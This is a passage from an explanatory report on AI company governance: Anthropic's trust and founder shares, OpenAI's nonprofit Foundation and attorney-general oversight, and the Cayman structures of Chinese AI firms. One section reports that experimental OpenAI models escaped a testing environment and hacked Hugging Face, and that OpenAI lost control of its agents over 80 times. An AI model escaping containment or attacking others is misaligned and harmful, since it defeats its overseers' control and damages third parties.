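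The company has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. They would owe the same balancing duty as the board of any Delaware benefit corporation, but the share's new holder, who would choose most of them, might prefer directors who gave little weight to the public's interests.

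### Who can sue the trustees

Suppose the trustees lose interest, reelecting the same directors every year and never asking about safety tests while the board approves one risky model after another. A member of the public could not sue the trustees. The state attorney general can enforce charitable trusts but could not enforce this one, because it is not charitable.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the right to sue to Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is ideal for protecting the public's interests. The board would decide whether Anthropic sued, and the trustees elect most of the board. Stockholders could complain that the trustees had neglected safety, but because the trust's purpose also includes investors' financial interests, they could also complain that the trustees cared too much about safety.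 They would usually have more money at stake in the second complaint.

The trustees have a broad right to request information from the company that is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that far exceeds the benefit. A request for the results of a failed biological weapons test should be easy to justify. If Anthropic refused anyway, the trustees could replace directors who supported the refusal, although the outcome might again depend on the seat with the founders' check.

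A suit against the trustees would probably go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, since the administrative trustee's presence ties the trust to the state. Delaware also limits forum clauses, so shareholders with claims against Anthropic's directors can still bring them in that court.

### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Critics of mission guardians usually worry that the guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter also worry about "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that guardians who can override investors and answer to nobody will defeat their own mission as well as harm investors.

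When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a separate board for the brand, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. They had the power to protect the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finances and operations. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities in protest. Unilever's stock fell 8% in the first week and was down more than a fifth after six months, according to Fortune (2026). Part of that decline came from Unilever's unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which hurt the shares in January 2022. That year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed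 to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, which left the directors with no power over the sales they had tried to stop.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman as a second case. They think Anthropic has less to fear, partly because its trustees may weigh profit alongside the mission, and partly because stockholders can remove them, a power the paper calls a "kill switch." They argue that investors would seldom need to use it, because trustees who knew they could lose their positions would avoid unreasonable decisions. Investors would also hesitate to remove trustees who were protecting humanity from a real danger, if only for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

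This reasoning works best when everyone can see whether a danger is real. In a dispute over a new model, investors and trustees might disagree about that. For example, a test might suggest that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, while the company's engineers think the result is an error. Investors could remove the trustees, sincerely believing them unreasonable, and nobody would know who was right until after the release.

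The evidence is also limited. Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which self-appointed guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit, and they acknowledge that such arrangements can work for decades. They exclude Hershey, which a trust controls, and Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because those bodies depend on the company's profits to fund their good works. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The Ben & Jerry's directors were also in an unusually weak position because Unilever ran the business and could work around them, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect the board that runs the company.

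The listing has since weakened the paper's reassurance to investors. When Fried and Reiter wrote the paper in May 2026, stockholders could still remove the trustees without every founder's consent. An outside investor who now thinks the trustees are destroying the company has to persuade all seven founders first.

### Founders and employees against the trustees

Tallarita has the opposite concern. He imagines a fight over whether to release an advanced model or delay it a couple of months for further tests. The founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights," he told NPR. The founders and employees would have a financial motive, since each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. If the delay cut the stock price by 10%, each founder would lose more than $2 billion on paper.

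The Class E shares make this alliance somewhat less likely. Employees receive those votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so the employees with the most say over the trust may be those who care least about getting richer. But a donor who expects the stock to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research also has a reason to want a high price, and might find it easier to justify the release for that reason.

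There is little evidence yet of how the trust would behave in such a fight. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the founders' agreement with the trust had helped them delay the release of Claude Mythos for several months in 2026, and that they believed they were ahead of their competitors at the time. A company in the lead loses less by waiting, and the episode did not show what the trustees could do without the founders' support.

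Anthropic justified the trust in 2023 by pointing to a gap in benefit corporation law. The law lets directors consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the directors' incentives still favor stockholders. The company argued that this matters more for AI than for most products because much of the potential harm would fall on people who never deal with the developer. It expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by giving executives reason to test models for catastrophic dangers rather than rush them to market.

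That is a good argument for letting people without a financial stake choose the board, but a weaker one for the founders' 50.1%, which the company added for the listing. Anthropic justifies founder control by saying in its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The claim is believable because they left OpenAI together and have promised most of their wealth to charity. But founder control still requires the public to rely on particular people, which the trust was supposed to make less necessary.

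The founders' votes protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors, a threat the trust could not handle alone. Without those votes, public investors would elect three directors and might vote to end the company's status as a public benefit corporation. The mission is much less protected from the founders themselves.

### What would survive a move to Nevada or Texas

Anthropic could probably reproduce its share classes in Texas or Nevada. Texas law allows SpaceX's Class B stock, whose holders elect just over half the board, and Nevada lets a company's charter give each class different voting rights. Anthropic could remain a benefit corporation in either state, under somewhat different rules.

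If Anthropic reincorporated in Texas, the trust would not have to move. The internal affairs doctrine applies the law of Anthropic's domicile to disputes within Anthropic, but the trust is a separate body that owns one of its shares. It could stay in Delaware, under Delaware trust law, and still elect Anthropic's directors. The company and its larger stockholders would keep whatever rights the trust agreement gives them to sue the trustees.

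The directors the trust elects would be harder to sue in either state, and in Texas Anthropic could also require shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing most derivative suits, as SpaceX does. The trustees would keep most of their power because they could still remove a careless director, but investors who relied on the courts would lose much of their protection.

The trustees would be stronger in one respect if Anthropic were incorporated in Nevada, where every class of stock must approve giving up benefit status. The trust owns the only Class T share, so it would have a veto.

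The move itself might be the greater danger to the trust. The founders' three directors and the holder of the disputed fourth trust seat could propose it over the objections of the other three directors. The Class F share could then carry the shareholder vote if the move counted as a general matter. The danger would depend largely on whether the charter let the trustees block a conversion that threatened their rights. According to Fried and Reiter, the charter in force before the listing protected the trust's power to elect directors but entitled the trustees only to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

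## State attorneys general and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is a charitable Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise it. In 2025 they pressed OpenAI to keep the Foundation in control of the company and to accept rules about how directors make safety decisions. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, so no attorney general can enforce its purpose. No other leading American developer has a parent that state officials supervise in this way.

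### Why attorneys general supervise charities

Shareholders can sue if directors misuse a company's money, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. States therefore authorize the attorney general to investigate charities and ask courts to stop directors from diverting charitable assets. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) accordingly identifies the beneficiaries Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents as "all of humanity."

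Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, have treated safety as part of this job. Before the restructuring, they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex.

Delaware has authority over the Foundation because the Foundation is domiciled there, and California has authority because its charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter answering critics who wanted Bonta to step in, touched on disputes over his office's authority and over whether California or Delaware law applied. Those disputes matter less now because OpenAI has signed a contract with California.

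### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California investigated the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. It still removed the profit caps, the newsletter Obsolete reported when the restructuring closed that October.

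The Foundation's stake, 26% when the restructuring closed, has probably shrunk since. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, estimates the stake at 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, assuming all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 went into new shares.

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class N. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

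Most of the people who exercise this control also run the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an original trustee of Anthropic's trust, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

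Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

California and OpenAI signed a contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that sets out the state's terms. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, in which Attorney General Jennings agreed not to oppose the deal in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found that they largely match.

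| Commitment | California | Delaware | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Yes | Yes | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues | Yes | Yes | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions this covers |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Yes | Yes | OpenAI can change the committee's powers after notifying the state |
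| Two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Yes | Yes | The other directors can serve on both |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Yes | Yes | OpenAI largely decides what to include |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Yes | Yes | The state receives notice but has no veto |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Yes | No | Gives way to the directors' duties under Delaware law |
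| The company remains a Delaware corporation | No | No | |

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the duty of an ordinary benefit corporation's directors, who may weigh profit against the public's interests. Suppose delaying a model by six months would cost OpenAI $5 billion. Its directors may not count that loss as a reason to release the model. But a director who wants the money can often find another argument for release, such as that a less careful rival would take the lead if OpenAI waited, or that patients need the model now.

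California can enforce its agreement in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. Some of the terms also give OpenAI a great deal of discretion. For example, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

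The notice rules give California time to act. A notice is not valid until it includes all the important facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. If he objects, he has to persuade a court to stop the proposal. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's control. To challenge that, the attorney general would have to argue that it violated the charity's purpose or broke the agreement.

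### Whether OpenAI could leave Delaware or California

To become a Texas corporation, the company would need the Foundation's written approval if the new charter disadvantaged the Class N stock. The states would be entitled to 21 days' notice if the move changed the mission or materially reduced the Class N rights. Neither requirement would clearly apply if the Texas charter copied the old terms exactly. But Jennings is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, and she could argue that the move was one. After the move, Texas law would govern the duties of the company's directors. The Foundation would still be a Delaware charity operating in California, so both attorneys general would keep their authority over it.

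Moving the Foundation's own domicile would matter more. Delaware's attorney general would probably lose much of her authority, but California's would keep his as long as the Foundation did business or held assets in California.

OpenAI could also move its offices. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California," but the clause Bonta's office signed is weaker. It lets the Foundation approve a move on 21 days' notice, and the commitment does not apply if the directors conclude that their duties require a move.

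### The November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board has tried to use its power against the wishes of employees and investors. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had no board seat and no vote.

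The directors still could not keep Altman out. Within three days Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

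The 2025 agreements would not have changed much about that week. An attorney general can sue a charity's directors, but cannot make engineers stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. The directors could also have defended Altman's return as the best way to save the charity's most valuable asset, and a court would probably have accepted that defense.

The safety committee's power is easier to use because a delayed release does not force employees to choose between the board and their chief executive. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is a partial answer to the criticism of Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on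 the business. *Not For Private Gain* notes, however, that outsiders do not know why the committee asked for the delays. OpenAI would have had little reason to resist if each delay lasted only a week.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether a private donor can enforce a charity's purpose when the attorney general does not sue. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused its founders of breaking a charitable trust by turning the organization into a profit-making business. Courts have traditionally left most such claims to attorneys general, partly to protect charities from suits by disappointed donors. Musk made California Attorney General Rob Bonta a party to the case, but Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

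OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because he had donated through an intermediary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and let the case go to trial.

On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cutoff dates for his claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. DW reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported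 the jury's finding.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* adds that the verdict did not settle whether donors can challenge such conversions, and the judge's pretrial ruling does not bind other courts. Attorneys general remain the only people outside OpenAI with a clear right to bring the claim. State law gives California's attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, whereas Musk had three at most.

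### What the attorneys general did in 2026

The agreements faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required," according to the Not For Private Gain campaign. People far below the board appear to have made this safety decision. A rule about what directors may consider has little effect on decisions that never reach them. The campaign could not determine whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. It also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both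 boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company ensured safety.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated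 Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and its caption does not cite the charity statute. Bonta could bring the same kind of claim against Anthropic or SpaceX, though no charity controls either company. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. So California's most forceful action against OpenAI did not require a nonprofit parent or any particular domicile.

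Charity law could still matter later. In July Aguilar and Bracy reported that Bonta's office, responding to their records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. If evidence in the nuisance case showed that directors had put growth ahead of safety, Bonta could also use it to argue that they had broken the 2025 agreement. Jennings's dealings with OpenAI since the restructuring are harder to follow because OpenAI's regular meetings with the attorneys general are private.

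### Attorneys general compared with shareholders

The best evidence that attorneys general can hold OpenAI to account is that the Foundation still controls it. OpenAI had planned to end that control but changed course after two attorneys general intervened. They owned no OpenAI stock, whereas a shareholder would need a 2% stake to enforce the company's duty to the public. Attorneys general are also supposed to represent the people a reckless release would endanger, whom shareholders do not represent.

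Attorneys general depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. The company promised California regular meetings and timely information, but Bonta accuses it in his complaint of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. The Foundation must pay for experts to review a proposed merger or change of mission, but not for anyone to watch its safety tests. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to study the restructuring, but Aguilar and Bracy complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received a fair price.

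Nobody can force an attorney general to act, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware both have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The agreement meant to protect the charity opens by praising the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state. Delaware wants to keep its incorporation business, and Senator Chris Coons welcomed the deal partly because it reinforced the state's position in corporate governance (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Bonta's November suit shows that these interests do not always prevail, but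 voters elect the attorney general in both states, and a successor might weigh them differently.

OpenAI's planned IPO will put more pressure on the agreements. The company filed confidentially in June 2026, about a week before 42 states subpoenaed it over consumer protection, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Investors may pay less for shares in a company whose directors must ignore profit when deciding safety questions. OpenAI could ask California to relax the terms, and Bonta or a successor could agree in writing without court or public approval.

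The same talks could make the terms stricter. In May a coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta to revisit the deal before the IPO and to check whether the Foundation's board was independent enough, according to Economic Security Project. Bonta has more leverage before the offering, when a lawsuit could delay it, than he will have once thousands of public investors have bought stock on the existing terms.

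## Offshore parent companies

The leading American AI developers have parent companies in the United States, but many of their Chinese rivals have parents in the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among them. Shareholders have weaker rights to sue and to see records in a Cayman company than in a Delaware one. But an offshore parent gives a company much less protection from governments. In April 2026, for example, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore and had a Cayman parent.

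### Why companies use offshore parents

An offshore parent is a company at the top of a group, incorporated in a place where the group does little or no business. MiniMax, which makes the chatbot app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, works mainly in Shanghai. Its parent's registered office is a post office box at a corporate services firm in Grand Cayman, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Under Cayman law, such a parent is an exempted company, meaning that it does business mainly outside the islands.

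Most Chinese founders choose the Cayman Islands to raise money from foreigners. Cayman law is based on English law, which international investors know, and it allows the preferred and super-voting shares that startups often issue. Stock exchanges in New York and Hong Kong routinely list Cayman companies.

The islands also charge no tax on company profits or dividends. The business still pays Chinese tax on what it earns in China, and investors still pay tax at home, but the islands add no third tax, an arrangement lawyers call tax neutrality.

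Secrecy has attracted some companies to offshore jurisdictions. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands historically put more weight on commercial privacy, while Hong Kong and Singapore made it easier to look up a company's shareholders and directors. Secrecy cannot be the main attraction for a listed company such as MiniMax, which must disclose its large shareholders. A few founders also want distance from their own government, as Manus's apparently did.

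### How a variable interest entity works

China limits foreign ownership in some industries. In many internet services, foreigners may own no more than half of the company that holds the license. A Cayman company counts as foreign even if its founders are Chinese, so many Chinese groups control the licensed business by contract instead of owning it. Accountants call a business controlled this way a variable interest entity (VIE). A typical group builds one as follows:

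1. The founders form a Cayman company, and foreign investors buy its shares.
2. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in mainland China, often through a Hong Kong company.
3. One or more Chinese citizens, usually including a founder, own a separate mainland company that holds the license. This company is the VIE.
4. The VIE agrees to pay the subsidiary most of its profits as service fees. The VIE's owners also pledge their shares to the subsidiary, hand over their votes and give it an option to buy the shares if Chinese law ever permits.
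5. Because the contracts give the Cayman company control and most of the profits, it can include the VIE's results in its own accounts.

Readboy, a Hong Kong-listed maker of learning devices, owns none of its operating company, which belongs entirely to two individuals. Jinxin Technology, a Cayman company, warned American investors of a similar arrangement when it applied to list on Nasdaq. An investor in such a group owns part of the Cayman parent and, through it, part of whatever the parent owns directly, but no part of the license or the VIE's other assets. If the VIE's owners broke the contracts, the group would have to enforce them in China, where a court might rule that the contracts illegally evaded the ownership limits.

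Alibaba's investors discovered this weakness in 2011. Its founder, Jack Ma, had moved the payments business Alipay into a company he controlled, and Alibaba then gave up the contracts that let it control Alipay. Ma said Chinese licensing rules required this. Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, said that Alibaba's board had not known about the transfer or approved it.

MiniMax used a VIE until June 2025. Its founder, Yan Junjie, and an employee were the registered owners of Shanghai MiniMax, which held an internet license. Before going public, the group bought Shanghai MiniMax for 9.9 million yuan and moved the licensed business, including two domain names, to new companies that Yan and the employee own. MiniMax's shareholders now have a stake in the business that develops the models, but the group still relies on the new companies to run some of its apps in China. It told investors that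 it could easily replace those companies.

A company can give up its variable interest entity (VIE) and keep its Cayman parent, as MiniMax did. The VIE affects what shareholders own, and Cayman law determines what they can do if the parent's directors misbehave.

### Directors' duties and shareholders' rights in the Cayman Islands

Cayman courts take directors' duties mainly from English case law. Directors must act honestly in what they believe to be the company's interests, use their powers for the proper purpose, avoid conflicts of interest and take reasonable care. A company can use its articles, the document that sets its internal rules, to excuse its directors from paying damages. The usual clause covers everything except dishonesty, fraud and "wilful default," which roughly means knowingly or recklessly neglecting a duty.

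*Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund v. Peterson* tested such a clause. Weavering, a hedge fund, collapsed in 2009 after investors learned that much of its supposed value lay in contracts with a company the fund's manager controlled. The fund's two directors, the manager's brother and stepfather, had signed the papers they received and asked almost no questions. In 2011 a Cayman judge ordered them to pay $111 million. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2015. It agreed that the directors had been negligent but found that the liquidators had not proved the directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

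Directors of a Cayman AI developer who never opened a safety report would probably owe no damages, and neither would directors of a Delaware company with the usual charter clause limiting their liability. Directors who deliberately kept the head of safety's warnings off the board's agenda might be liable in either place.

The bigger difference is who can sue. Under *Foss v. Harbottle*, an 1843 English decision that Cayman courts follow, the company itself must normally sue over a wrong done to it. A shareholder can ask the court for permission to sue on the company's behalf, but must show that the claim falls within an exception. The most important exception applies when the wrongdoers control the company and have enriched themselves at its expense. Carelessness that did not benefit the directors usually does not qualify.

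A Cayman developer's minority shareholders would thus have a reasonable chance of suing if the company sold AI chips cheaply to the founder's other business, but very little chance of suing over a reckless release from which the directors gained nothing. SpaceX's 3% threshold, by contrast, bars small shareholders from bringing derivative suits on any subject but would let a large one sue over such a release.

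Shareholders can still sue over harm to their own rights. In 2024 the Privy Council, the Cayman Islands' final court of appeal, ruled that a shareholder could challenge new shares that directors had allegedly issued to dilute its votes. A shareholder can also ask the court to wind up the company if that would be "just and equitable," and the court can instead order someone to buy the shareholder's shares. Cayman courts do not have American-style class actions.

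A shareholder would also struggle to find evidence. Cayman law gives her no general right to see board minutes, but a Delaware shareholder with a proper purpose can obtain them. Holders of a fifth of a Cayman company's shares can ask the court to appoint an inspector, though few outside investors own that much of a large developer.

Anyone can pay the Cayman registrar for the names of a company's current directors, but its articles of association and list of shareholders are private. Since 2024 most Cayman companies have had to report the people who own or control at least 25% of them, and journalists and researchers investigating money laundering can apply to see the information. The US Treasury dropped its similar requirement for American companies in 2025. So the Cayman government may now know more about who owns a private company there than the federal government knows about a private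 company in Delaware.

### What a Hong Kong or US listing adds

MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange's rules gave its shareholders several rights that Cayman law does not. Yan and his co-founder, Yun Yeyi, own shares with ten votes each. Excluding the new shares sold in the IPO, they had about 31% of the stock and 81% of the votes. But Hong Kong's rules require one vote per share on five matters, which MiniMax listed in a draft of its prospectus: amending the company's constitution, changing the rights of a class of shares, choosing or removing independent directors, choosing or removing auditors, and winding up the company. If an independent director objected to an unsafe model, the founders could not use their extra votes to remove that director.

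A founder's extra votes end if the founder dies, leaves the board, becomes incapacitated or transfers the shares. Zuckerberg refused to support a similar clause at Meta. Yan and Yun also had to promise the company that they would follow the voting rules. That promise lasts only while the company is listed, and any shareholder can enforce it in Hong Kong's courts.

Hong Kong also requires independent shareholders to vote on larger deals with insiders. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) called a meeting for such a vote and included advice from an independent financial adviser. In Delaware, approval by a committee of disinterested directors would usually be enough. Hong Kong's securities regulator can also ask a court to make directors compensate a listed company, wherever it is incorporated. This power is particularly useful at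 a Cayman company, because its shareholders have great difficulty suing.

A US listing gives investors the protection of American securities fraud law, but many Cayman companies qualify as foreign private issuers, which are exempt from some other federal rules. Alibaba and Baidu have both used this status. Foreign private issuers do not have to file quarterly reports or follow the federal rules on shareholder votes, including Rule 14a-8. An investor can therefore use that rule to propose an AI safety report at Alphabet but not at Alibaba. The exchanges also let these companies follow their home country's practice on many points, such as whether most directors must be independent.

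Investors who win a fraud case in the United States may still have trouble collecting. The directors and assets of these companies are mostly in China, whose courts rarely enforce American judgments. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving securities records to foreign regulators without permission.

The table shows what an investor in a Cayman company can expect from each set of rules.

| Shareholder's question | Cayman law alone | With a primary Hong Kong listing | With a US listing as a foreign private issuer |
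| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can I see board minutes? | No | No | No |
| Can I propose a resolution? | Only if the articles allow it | Yes, with 10% of the votes, counted one per share | Only if the articles allow it |
| Will shareholders vote on insider deals? | Not usually | Yes, on larger ones | Not usually |
| How often will I see results? | No requirement to publish them | Twice a year | Usually twice a year |
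| Do a founder's extra votes end at death? | Only if the articles require it | Yes, for companies that listed under the 2018 rules | Only if the articles require it |

Hong Kong's oversight of a company also depends on whether its listing there is primary or secondary. The exchange exempts companies with a secondary listing from many of its rules because it expects their main exchange to supervise them. According to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026), Baidu plans to make its Hong Kong listing primary, which would let mainland investors buy the stock more easily. More of Hong Kong's rules would then apply to Baidu, although older companies can keep some voting arrangements that new companies cannot adopt.

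### China's pressure to bring parents home

China's securities regulator said in March 2026 that it had told some "red-chip" companies, which own mainland businesses through an offshore parent, to unwind that structure before listing. According to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026), about a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved in 2025 involved offshore holdings.

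StepFun, a Shanghai developer with heavy state backing, complied quickly. By May it had reportedly dismantled its offshore structure and become a mainland joint-stock company, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, took longer to decide. Mainland law has no equivalent of the simple conversion a Delaware company can use to move to Texas, so Moonshot planned to buy back investors' shares in its Cayman company, let them reinvest the money in its main Chinese company, and dissolve the Cayman one. finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026) described the move as finished in October, while wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said it was nearly finished. Moonshot hopes to go public in Hong Kong in early 2027 at a value of about $50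 billion, so it has a strong reason to do what the regulator wants.

Beijing says it wants better transparency and corporate governance, and it probably also wants to keep control of important technology. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) discusses the pressure on red-chip companies together with the order against Meta's purchase of Manus. The order came a month after the regulator's announcement, so it cannot have started the campaign. But Meta had announced the deal in December, and that may have alarmed officials before the regulator's announcement.

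A company's return to China does not necessarily give ordinary investors more power. DeepSeek, which has always been a mainland company, raised $7.4 billion in June 2026. China Money Network reports that its commercial investors received no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years, while a state-backed AI fund received voting rights and could sell at any time. A Cayman company could have offered its private investors equally poor terms, but it was unusual that the only new investor with a vote answered to the state.

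### Manus and Meta

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as comparing prices and building websites. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022. In 2023 the group added a Singapore company wholly owned by a Cayman Islands company, Butterfly Effect Holding, according to corporate records cited in The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal* (2026). In 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore.

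Manus had several reasons to leave China. The United States had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were located. Xiao also thought that overseas users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users. A Cayman parent alone would not have avoided the investment and sales restrictions, which depended on more than where a company was incorporated.

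Meta announced on December 29, 2025, that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's foreign investment security review office prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in AI under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

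The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law does not let the parties appeal. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* reconstructs a likely argument from the statutes. China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreigners who invest in the country "directly or indirectly," and the review rules cover deals that give them actual control of a business in key technologies. Engineers in Beijing had built the first version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Officials could therefore treat the purchase of a Singapore company as an indirect purchase of a Chinese project. This reading is plausible and fits the official wording, which referred to a "project," not to shares in a particular company.

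China also had practical ways to make the companies obey. Manus's founders are Chinese citizens, and the authorities reportedly stopped two of them from traveling abroad (Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, 2026). Both appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, after the deal collapsed. Meta earns a lot of money from Chinese advertisers.

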